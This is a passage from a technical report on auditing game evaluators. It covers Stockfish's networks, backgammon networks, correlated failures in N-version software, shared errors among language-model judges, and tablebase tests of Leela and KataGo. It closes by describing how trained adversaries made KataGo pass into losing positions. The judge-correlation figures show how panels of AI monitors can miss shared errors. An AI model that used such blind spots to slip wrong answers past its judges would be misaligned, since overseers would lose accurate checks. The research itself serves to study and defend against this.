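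Xu's results are the closest thing in chess to an experiment on premise 4. In its intended role, evaluating positions with a large material lead, the small network made the engine about 2 Elo stronger in two tests of more than 60,000 games each. When Xu had it evaluate every position, including balanced ones, it was 318 Elo weaker than a network of the same size trained on ordinary data, which means it would score about 14% of the points against that network. An auditor who tested the small network only on positions with a large material lead would have missed this weakness.

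The experiment shows that an evaluator can be good enough for a top engine on one class of position and very poor on the rest. It is an extreme case, since most networks train on positions of every kind and their performance should drop less between simple cases and hard ones. Xu also ran the comparison on his own computer, with a fixed number of positions per move.

Whether the small network was good enough even there depends on the test. Jouni Uski, another forum member, complained that the two-network version did worse than Stockfish 16 on every test suite he tried. Someone else replied sarcastically that test suites might have nothing to do with engine development. The two views are compatible because test suites collect unusual positions, and Elo is an average over games in which such positions are rare.

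### How the piece count lost its last job

The developers kept adjusting when the engine uses each of the two networks. In June 2024, Xu lowered the threshold for positions with few pawns and added a second check (*Dev Builds » 20240601-1756*). Stockfish's 2025 source code contains later versions of both steps. If the piece count favors either side by more than 962 units, the small network scores the position. If that score is within 236 units of zero, the engine discards it and uses the big network instead.

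The second step is a small audit. If the count shows one side winning easily but the small network's score shows a close game, the engine runs a more accurate evaluation. This check finds only the errors that the count and the small network do not share.

Some hard cases got through. In May 2026, anematode (2026) removed the small network in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* and mentioned a test game in which the engine had misjudged a fortress. The material difference was above the threshold, so the engine sent every position in the fortress to the small network, which apparently also evaluated them as a clear advantage. The fortress was hard because the piece count was misleading, but the engine used that same count to identify simple cases.

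Removing the small network did not pass its tests. The engine lost about 3 Elo over 33,696 games at a short time limit and about 0.5 Elo over 386,998 games at a very long one. The developers accepted the change anyway. Keeping two kinds of network meant maintaining and training both, and anematode argued that the small one was doing harm. Without it, the engine searched about 2.5% fewer positions per second. A slowdown of that size should have lowered its Elo by more than the tests showed, so better evaluation must have recovered part of the loss.

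With only one network left, the engine no longer needed the piece count to choose between networks, and six days later Nurnberg (2026) deleted it in *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944*. Stockfish 19, released on 5 September 2026, therefore does not use it. According to Stockfish's release notes, retiring the second network improved play in positions that it had handled badly. Over six years, the written rule went from being the whole evaluation to being part of it, then became a test for easy positions, and was finally removed from this part of the engine.

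Written rules can still be useful for auditing despite this history. An auditor can use a rule that is too slow for an engine, as long as it is correct. But the developers could safely use a rule only in positions where the choice of evaluator hardly mattered. An auditor who keeps to positions where the rule is safe will therefore learn mostly about positions of that kind.

### The backgammon dispute

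In 1998 two groups disagreed about how much a backgammon network had learned, and much of the dispute was over what one can infer from a result against a simple opponent.

In 1992, Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained networks by temporal-difference learning, in which a program plays against itself and adjusts its estimate of the expected result after each move. These networks led to TD-Gammon, one of the best backgammon players in the world. Pollack and Blair suspected that this success owed more to the game than to the learning method. Dice force a program to explore many kinds of position, and a backgammon player usually keeps some chance of winning until the two sides have passed each other, so a program can learn from nearly every game. They tested this idea with hill-climbing, because if even such a weak method worked, temporal-difference learning could not be essential.

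Their network had the same basic design as one of Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights. After 100,000 generations it won 40% of its games against Pubeval, and their best networks won about 45%. They concluded that their networks had reached "similar levels of skills" to Tesauro's networks of 1992.

But nobody had played those networks against Pubeval. Tesauro's published results were against another program, Gammontool, which Pollack and Blair could not obtain. Tesauro had also let Gammontool play both sides of the race, the last phase of the game, when the opposing pieces have passed each other and can no longer interfere. Pollack and Blair's network had to play its own races, and they admitted it played them weakly.

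Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, settled the factual question by running his old networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games per test:

| Hidden units | Against Gammontool, which plays all races | Against Pubeval, which plays all races | Against Pubeval, whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.4% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| 20 | 61.9% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
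| 40 | 65.5% | 61.1% | 60.2% |

The fair comparison is between 55.7% and the rival's 40% to 45%. Over 10,000 games the standard error is about half a percentage point, so luck cannot explain the difference. Tesauro estimated that one percentage point against Pubeval is worth about 35 points on the rating scale for human players. The gap would then be 400 to 550 points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one, though this conversion is less certain than the percentages. Pollack and Blair thought that backgammon programs often form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When that happens, a result against one opponent is a poor guide to results against others.

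Tesauro also offered an explanation. Pubeval consists of two linear functions of the board, one for races and one for everything else. In a linear function, each man on each point adds a fixed amount, whatever else is on the board. Six blocked points in a row form a prime, a wall that no man can cross because a die shows at most six. Blocking the sixth point is worth far more when the other five are already blocked, but a linear function adds the same amount either way. A network with hidden units can represent such combinations, so it should be able to beat Pubeval, as Tesauro's networks did. Because the rival program could not even match Pubeval, he suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear approximation.

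The 40% score against Pubeval is, on its own, weak evidence that Pollack and Blair's network was linear, because a fully nonlinear network could have scored the same. A network can lose to Pubeval because it is linear, or because it has learned some combinations of features but has poor weights elsewhere. Pubeval also had the advantage of being trained by Tesauro on the choices of human experts, so its formula is simple but its learned weights reflect some of their judgement. A linear function that had to learn from its own games might well lose to it.

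Tesauro's second piece of evidence is better. He repeated the hill-climbing experiment with slightly different noise and reached 41% at most. When progress stopped, the weights were still very small. Each hidden unit passes its total input *x* through the function

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}\approx\frac12+\frac{x}{4}\quad\text{for small } x.$$

The straight line that approximates the logistic function near zero is off by about 0.00002 at *x* = 0.1 and by 0.12 at *x* = 2. If the input to every unit stays near zero, the whole network is close to a weighted sum of its inputs, even if it could represent more complex functions. Tesauro had examined his own copy rather than Pollack and Blair's network, and he called this explanation a working hypothesis.

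The dispute matters for auditing because a network that performs about as well as a reference rule may have learned nothing beyond what the rule contains. Pollack and Blair took their network's respectable score against Pubeval as a sign that it had learned what Tesauro's had, but a second, somewhat worse linear function would be expected to score about the same. Winning clearly against Pubeval requires something that Pubeval lacks, so a 60% win rate is better evidence that a network handles combinations well than any degree of similarity to Pubeval could be.

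### What failing a simple case shows

Tesauro's reasoning contains the best reply to this criticism, which is that failing a simple test is informative even though passing one may prove little. An evaluator that cannot match a linear function, or that scores a lone queen below a pawn, is not worth testing on anything harder.

The arithmetic supports the reply when the failure is gross. Suppose a programming error makes a network agree with the rule on only 90% of simple cases, compared with 99% for a working network. The faulty network would agree on 100 cases in a row about once in 38,000 attempts. Ten disagreements in 100 cases would multiply the odds of a fault by nearly two million. A hundred simple cases are an excellent test for broken evaluators, and the test takes little effort. But they don't distinguish a working network that is good on hard cases from one that is bad on them, and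 premise 4 depends on that distinction.

Before attributing a failure to the evaluator, the auditor should also rule out cases where the piece count is at fault, such as a half-finished exchange of queens.

Even a real failure may be confined to the simple cases. Races are the easiest part of backgammon to judge because neither side can block or hit the other, and Berliner had already computed exact tables for the very end of them. Yet Tesauro's 1992 networks played races badly. In a passage that Pollack and Blair quote, he reported that they scored about 65% on 248 racing positions, substantially worse than networks that specialised in races. An auditor who had started with the racing positions might have rejected those networks, although they were better than Pubeval overall. Letting Pubeval play the races raised the 20-unit network's score only from 55.7% to 57.1%.

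The weakness was easy to repair, because a program can tell when the two sides have passed each other and switch to a different evaluator. Pubeval does this with its second linear function, and Azaria and Sipper gave each of their evolved programs a separate formula for races. Chess has no equally clear sign that a position is a fortress.

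## When the rule and the network make the same mistakes

Stockfish's check missed the fortress because the piece count and the small network apparently made the same mistake. Comparing two evaluators reveals an error only if one of them does not make it.

According to Premise 3 of the audit argument, agreement between the rule and the network is a sign that the network tracks the right quantity. This is reasonable if the two would agree mainly because both are right. But if they tend to err in the same direction on the same cases, they will also agree where both are wrong. The auditor could rule this out by knowing that the rule was right on every test case, but nobody knows that about a heuristic score. Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer with N-version programming, in which separate programs vote.

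### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million. Supporters of N-version programming hoped for similar gains by having programmers write versions of the same program without contact. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures of such versions were independent.

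Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same errors from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

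Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of inputs on which two or more failed would be about 127. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson found in a first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared education does not explain the result. One Virginia program failed on only 71 inputs, and two Irvine programs also failed on all 71. If all three gave the same wrong results, comparing the Virginia program with either Irvine program would have revealed none of its errors.

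Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot about 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. But identical mistakes did not always cause joint failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer after rounding. This made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

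Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on how the programs were written. They objected that the student programmers had followed no common development method and that 200 tests were too few. They also pointed to their own later experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA inputs might have been unusually difficult. They added that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement, since the students had already tested their own work. The later UCLA experiment had not tested independence, because it counted faults rather than inputs on which programs failed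 together. Counting faults can mislead because seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson had found. A group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had since run the relevant test on 20 programs written for NASA by a method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence.

Another criticism, from Mark Joseph, matters more for audits than it did for the original dispute. He argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every joint failure. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. That is a good reply for missile defence, but an auditor learns something whenever two wrong answers differ. Because the 1,255 inputs include every joint failure, they are an upper limit on the cases in which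 two programs gave the same wrong result. When an evaluator only picks the winning side, there is just one wrong answer, so two evaluators that are both wrong always agree.

Voting still helped: groups of three programs failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

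### Joint failure when inputs differ in difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers have no contact and nothing in common, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program, picked at random from all those that programmers might write for the task, fails on input *x*. For any particular input, two separately written programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². For an input drawn at random, the chance is the average of θ² over all inputs. Since the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean,

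$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the rate of joint failure under independence. The variance is never negative, and is zero only if practically all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose θ is 0.001 on 95% of inputs and 0.2 on the other 5%. The average program then fails on 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01095 of the inputs. If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on the same input would be 0.01095², or about 0.00012. The actual chance is 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.0020, which is about 17 times as high.

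When one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one. The failure raises that probability from 5% to 0.01/0.01095, or 91%, and raises the chance that the second program also fails from 1.1% to 18%. If both programs give the same wrong answer when they fail, comparing them will miss 18% of each program's errors, which many auditors would accept. But this share depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. If each program's chance of failing is 0.9 on 1.1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest, the average failure rate is the same, but the comparison misses about 82% of the errors.

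Adding more programs lowers the failure rate on some inputs and raises it on others. On inputs where θ, the chance that a single program fails, is 0.2, a majority of three programs fails 10% of the time. Where θ is 0.6, the majority fails 65% of the time, and adding more programs raises that rate further.

### Two methods with different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all work in the same way, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), let the two programs come from different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. On input *x*, the chance that both fail is θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*), and the average over inputs is

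$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be if the two methods failed independently.

Take the same numbers as before, but let the 5% of inputs that are hard for A be different from the 5% that are hard for B. On each of these two groups, the chance of a joint failure is 0.2 × 0.001, and on the remaining 90% of inputs it is 0.001². The total is

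$$2\times 0.05\times 0.0002+0.9\times 0.000001\approx 0.000021.$$

Two programs from different methods fail together about a sixth as often as independence predicts, and about a hundredth as often as two programs from the same method. Each program still fails on 1.1% of inputs, so the entire reduction comes from the programs failing on different inputs.

But the gain is easy to lose. In this example the covariance becomes positive once more than 5% of A's hard inputs, the overlap expected by chance, are also hard for B. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation between two difficulty functions was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in another experiment, which they call rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Using different methods still carries less risk of joint failure than Eckhardt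 and Lee's model suggests. The chance that two programs from different methods fail together is never higher than the average of the chances for a pair from A and a pair from B.

### Where a written rule and a chess network stand

People choose a written rule's terms, while training sets a network's weights. Because these methods differ, Littlewood and Miller's model is the better description, but it allows the covariance to be positive or negative. The sign probably varies with the type of position. The forks and promoting pawns that Pálsson and Björnsson found were hard for Stockfish's formula but not for its network. Fortresses were hard for the formula, the piece count and the small network. All three score a position without looking ahead, and a fortress may become apparent only after many moves without progress.

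Any static evaluator, whether written or learned, should have difficulty with positions whose result depends on a long sequence of exact moves. If such positions make up even a modest share of each evaluator's errors, the overall covariance of those errors will be positive, and it is safer to assume that it is. Neither of the detailed comparisons of Stockfish's formula with a network can show whether the covariance is positive, because they mostly measured how well one evaluator predicted the other rather than how often both were wrong.

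If an adjudicator is available, an auditor can measure the covariance for one particular rule and one particular network. Littlewood and colleagues show that the same formula holds when each program's difficulty function is replaced by a record of its results, with 1 for each case it fails and 0 for each success. In the earlier example of 1,000 positions, the covariance is zero if the errors are independent. If all 20 of the network's errors are among the rule's 150, it is 0.020 − 0.003 = 0.017.

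To tell these situations apart, the auditor has to send the adjudicator some agreements as well as the disagreements. In the same example, a random check of 200 agreements will find no error 44% of the time if the errors are independent, but only about 0.5% of the time if they overlap completely. Several errors among the agreements would be a clear warning that the rule and the network share their mistakes.

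Repairing a network can also increase the overlap between its errors and the rule's. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Suppose developers search a set of positions for those where the rule is right and the network is wrong, then retrain the network until it gets them all right. If retraining introduces no new errors, the network's only remaining errors in that set are ones it shares with the rule. Repeating the search would find none of them, however many there were.

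### Networks trained on the rule's own scores

So far the rule and the network have had separate origins. Stockfish's first networks, however, were trained on targets from searches that used the classical formula. Stockfish's August 2020 announcement describes these searches as being of "moderate" depth. Any errors in the formula that the searches did not correct remained in the targets.

Search removes some kinds of error much better than others. Suppose the formula doesn't account for a fork that wins a rook. A search of a few moves reaches the position after the capture, where the formula counts the pieces correctly, so the training target is right. Now suppose the formula's penalty for an isolated pawn is half a pawn too large. If the pawn is still isolated at the end of every line, every score contains the same error, and so does the target. A network that learned such targets perfectly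 would score the fork correctly but repeat the formula's error on the isolated pawn. An auditor might take that match as confirmation that the penalty is right, although the network learned it from the formula.

A network can learn errors from a written evaluation in this way and still be much stronger than that evaluation. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, trained a small network for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, starting from a very simple written evaluation that consisted only of tables giving each piece a value for each square. They took positions from 44,000 grandmaster games and 30,000 games between engines, added every position reachable from these in one move, and kept only the quiet ones. A position counted as quiet if neither king was in check and the written score was within 60 centipawns of the score after a quiescence search and within 70 centipawns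 of the score after a full search.

The engine with the network won 65% of its games against the engine with the written tables, a lead of about 100 Elo. But Tan and Watkinson Medina had filtered the training data to keep only positions where the rule differed from its own search by at most 0.7 pawns. A close match between the network and the rule in quiet positions would therefore be expected, and would be weak evidence that either was right.

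They also report that the old engine regularly fell into opening traps, such as one where the opponent gives up four pawns for a mating attack, and that the new engine has "no such blindspots". They base this on the engine's style of play and give no count of such positions for either engine. The filter could even let errors of this type through. If the attack extends beyond the search depth, the rule's score and the search's score both include the extra pawns and match, so the position passes as quiet and enters the training data with the wrong score. The network may have learned to recognise the danger from related positions, but its training targets would not have corrected it on these.

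Stockfish's later networks had another source of training data. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the Leela Chess Zero team provided billions of positions for the network in Stockfish 14, released in July 2021. Leela, like AlphaZero, learned from its own games. To the extent that the training targets come from Leela's scores and game results, the network does not inherit its agreement with the classical formula, so that agreement is better evidence that both capture something true about chess. Both may still fail on the same difficult positions. If developers took only the positions from Leela and scored them with Stockfish, the formula could still influence the new network through the earlier ones.

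Pálsson and Björnsson studied Stockfish 14.1, so the similar piece values they found in the formula and the network probably owe less to the network having learned from the formula than they would have in 2020. AlphaZero was trained without Stockfish's formula, so the match between its activations and Stockfish's score is even more informative. But Stockfish's network is now trained on Leela's data. An auditor who used Leela to decide between the formula and the network would have to ask whether Leela's evaluations matched the network's because the network was right or because it had learned from Leela.

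A rule and a network can share an error even if they don't come from the same evaluator, because both may have learned from the same misleading data. In some hospital records, for example, asthma seemed to protect patients with pneumonia.

### Language models as judges

Language models now often judge other models' answers, and developers combine several judges in the hope that their errors will differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' errors overlap, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

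Agreement expected from random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options seem plausible to everyone. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others, so the questions alone do not explain the agreement. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell whether two evaluators have a common origin.

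These shared errors distort any audit that uses one model's answers as the reference. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and the model under test 70%, with both wrong on 15%. Both are then right on 65%. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge will accept wrong answers on another 9% of questions, and the model will appear to be 74% accurate. The audit underestimates a model that is better than the judge, because the judge rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges did overrate weaker models and underrate stronger ones.

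Panels of judges suffer from the same overlap. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

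All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of those (90.9%), so they all gave the same wrong answer on 29. On the other 22, they were split between the two wrong answers. Comparing their answers would have flagged those 22 items but not the 29.

Kohli's figures may overstate the shared errors somewhat. People often disagree about such sentences, and if the majority view is mistaken or only one of several reasonable readings, judges with a different reading all count as wrong together. But when Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the annotators disagreed, differences in difficulty for people explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's 72% accuracy and the 94% expected from independent judges.

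Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included stronger and more recent judges. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers. The results for 400 pairs were as follows, where open-weight models are ones whose weights anyone can download:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
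| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how difficult the open-weight models found each pair hardly changed the correlation among the stronger models. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models of similar ability share errors, but their experiment does not identify the cause. The panel of three also had the most accurate majority despite having the fewest effective judges, so a more independent panel is not necessarily more accurate.

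For an audit, the most relevant figure is the correlation between the errors of a strong judge and those of an open-weight one, which averaged only 0.07. Suppose a strong judge is wrong on 80 of 1,000 pairs. A second judge of the same strength, with an error correlation of 0.56, will disagree with it on about 65 pairs, and reviewing those will reveal 32 of the 80 errors. An open-weight judge with 66% accuracy will disagree with it on about 348 pairs, and reviewing those will reveal 44. The weaker judge reveals more errors because its own overlap less with the strong judge's, but each additional error takes more than 20 extra reviews to find.

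## Deciding who is wrong with exact references

Each of those reviews needs an adjudicator to settle which judge was right. A few tests don't need one, such as checking that a Go program gives a position and its mirror image the same score.

### Four kinds of adjudicator

The rules of the game are the most authoritative reference. They determine the result of any finished game, and applying them takes almost no computation, but they assign no result before the game ends. An auditor can have two programs play a position out, but the result depends on the programs' mistakes as well as on the position.

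Solved positions come next. A tablebase is computed backwards from finished games, so it has the same authority as the rules. Chess tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, so they don't cover most positions in a normal game. An eighth piece could stand on any of nearly 60 empty squares, and each further piece multiplies the number of positions in the same way. In Go, exact solvers exist only for small boards and for endgames with a special structure.

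A much deeper search can serve as a reference for any position. For example, a program that examines a million positions per move can check one that examines a thousand. But the deeper search usually scores positions with the same network, so it may repeat the network's errors. It is also slow. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), the Go program KataGo needs over an hour per move to make 10 million visits (the unit of search in Go programs), even on high-end consumer hardware.

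Experts can judge positions that no solver covers and explain their verdicts, but they are slow and sometimes wrong. When Stockfish's formula and its network disagreed about king safety, Pálsson and Björnsson could rely only on their own inspection.

This order has exceptions. An expert who can show a short forced line ending in checkmate or a capture is in effect relying on the rules, and may be more reliable than a very deep search.

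### Leela Chess Zero with three or four pieces

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used tablebases to check the moves of Leela Chess Zero. They covered all won and drawn positions in nine types of endgame, except those where every move leads to the same result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

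They tested a strong network and a weak one from an early stage of training. Each network first played the move to which it gave the highest probability, and then chose again after a search of 400 simulated lines. These are the error rates for the endgames with four pieces, calculated from the published counts:

| Endgame | Positions (millions) | Weak network | Weak, with search | Strong network | Strong, with search |
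|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2.06 | 8.5% | 0.62% | 0.15% | 0.0018% |
| Queen against rook | 1.58 | 8.9% | 0.24% | 0.25% | 0.0029% |
| Rook against rook | 2.43 | 7.3% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Pawn against pawn | 4.73 | 10.0% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.0089% |
| Pawn against queen | 4.32 | 10.4% | 1.09% | 0.14% | 0.0003% |
| Pawn against rook | 5.51 | 11.7% | 1.10% | 0.24% | 0.0036% |
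| **All six** | **20.63** | **10.0%** | **0.83%** | **0.23%** | **0.0035%** |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. With three pieces on the board it made none.

The network's errors were concentrated in unusual positions. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions were draws, and without search the strong network erred in about 2% of them, more than ten times its error rate for wins. Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by decision depth. For a win, this is the number of half-moves to checkmate with best play. For a draw, it is the longest the player could hold out after a losing move. Without search, the network did worse at depths that few positions have. Perhaps few such positions occurred in training, but the study did not count them. Search removed all the mistakes at low depths, leaving only those in positions where checkmate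 was many moves away.

Search could also replace a good move with a bad one. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability (0.356 against 0.348), but it gave the position after the king move a higher value (0.146 against 0.105). The search relied on those values and still chose the king move after 1,600 simulations. It switched permanently to the pawn move at about 2,700 simulations. In another position, the network's first choice was wrong but its values were right, and the search corrected the choice after a few simulations.

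These results concern moves. Haque and colleagues left the accuracy of the network's values, which this report calls evaluations, for later work.

### Stockfish and Leela on the same positions

Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, applied the same definition of a mistake to both engines. They used endgames with three and four pieces, and a 1% sample of six endgames in which White has two pieces besides the king and Black has a single pawn. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the won positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. The differences between endgames were much larger than these averages suggest:

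| Endgame | Correct result | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Rook against pawn | Win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Rook against rook | Win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Queen and bishop against pawn | Win | 0.40% | 1.14% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |

Leela did better in most endgames with four pieces, and Stockfish in most of those with five. The researchers then let both engines search 400 positions per move in four sets where their error rates had differed widely. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela stayed ahead.

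Two details of the set-up make the figures for Stockfish hard to interpret. The researchers set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option offered, although Stockfish can play far better. Stockfish's network scores positions rather than assigning probabilities to moves, and the paper does not explain how the engine chose a move without search.

According to the tablebase, Stockfish made 39,490 mistakes and Leela 13,028 in won positions with a rook against a pawn. Even if Stockfish was also wrong everywhere Leela was, the two engines chose different moves in at least 26,462 positions where Stockfish was wrong. Without the tablebase, an auditor would see that the moves differed but would not know which one threw away the win, or whether both won.

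Sadmine and colleagues also looked at won positions in which White attacks Black's last pawn, because human players rarely miss a chance to take it. They were surprised by how many of Stockfish's mistakes occurred in these positions, but that is partly because the positions are common. With a queen and bishop against a pawn, White attacked the pawn in 49% of the positions that Stockfish got wrong and 53% of those it got right. The clear exception was a queen and rook against a pawn, where the shares were 87% and 57.5%. From these figures, Stockfish's error rate in that endgame was about 0.39% when White attacked the pawn and 0.08% when the pawn was safe, so it made mistakes more often in the positions that look easier to a person.

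### KataGo on solvable Go endgames

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty.

Late in a game, safe stones may divide the board into areas that no longer affect each other. An exact solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results, which lets it solve endgames that last more than 60 moves. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go. White can win each of them by half a point, so a tiny error loses the game. They also used equivalent versions with clearer borders between the areas, and two larger sets of positions derived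 from the problems. KataGo's strong network chose a winning move this often:

| Set | Positions | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Versions with clear borders | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94% | 98% |
| Reduced versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Many positions in the two larger sets have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have one or two. Part of the difference may therefore be luck.

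Husna and Müller then increased the search in steps from 100 visits to 102,400. The strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo began to choose a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. Its estimated chance of winning was high for all the moves it considered, so the search had little basis for distinguishing them. In another problem, where only one move wins, KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at below 40% for every move. After 25,600 visits, almost all of its search went to a losing move. KataGo performed especially poorly on long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture that was worth slightly less.

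An auditor who used KataGo's deepest search to check its shallower ones would sometimes have overruled a correct answer.

As with Berliner's backgammon tables, an exact verdict depends on the question asked. The solver also calculates how much each move gains in its own area, and in 345 of the reduced positions, one move gained more than any other. The strong network played a winning move in all 345, but it played the move with the largest gain in only 73% of them. By that stricter standard, its error rate would be 27%, although none of those errors would have lost KataGo the game.

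### How KataGo lost by passing

The positions in these studies came from endgame databases and puzzle books. Wang and colleagues instead trained opponents, called adversaries, to lead KataGo into positions that it misjudged. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching for a move, it could run KataGo's network to predict the reply.

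The first adversary exploited the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then usually agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not avoid capture if play continued, and remove them before counting. Computer programs often use Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no such agreement. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that connects, through other empty intersections, only to their own stones. If a few dead enemy stones remain in a large empty area, the area connects to both colours and neither player scores it. KataGo's version of the rules first removes stones trapped inside groups that are provably safe, but most groups don't meet that strict standard.

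The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. KataGo lost this way in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when one more pass would make it lose by about 86.

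KataGo lost under these rules. A Go player might object that it had won by any sensible standard, since it could have captured the scattered stones. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that its developers had trained it on these rules, among others. However, the defeats are weak evidence of how well KataGo judges which stones are dead, and the trick stopped working once it searched at least 32 visits per move.

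A written rule also stopped the trick. Some groups are pass-alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture them even if their owner passes on every turn. A short algorithm from 1976 finds these groups exactly. Wang and colleagues used it to forbid KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory, and the adversary then lost every game.

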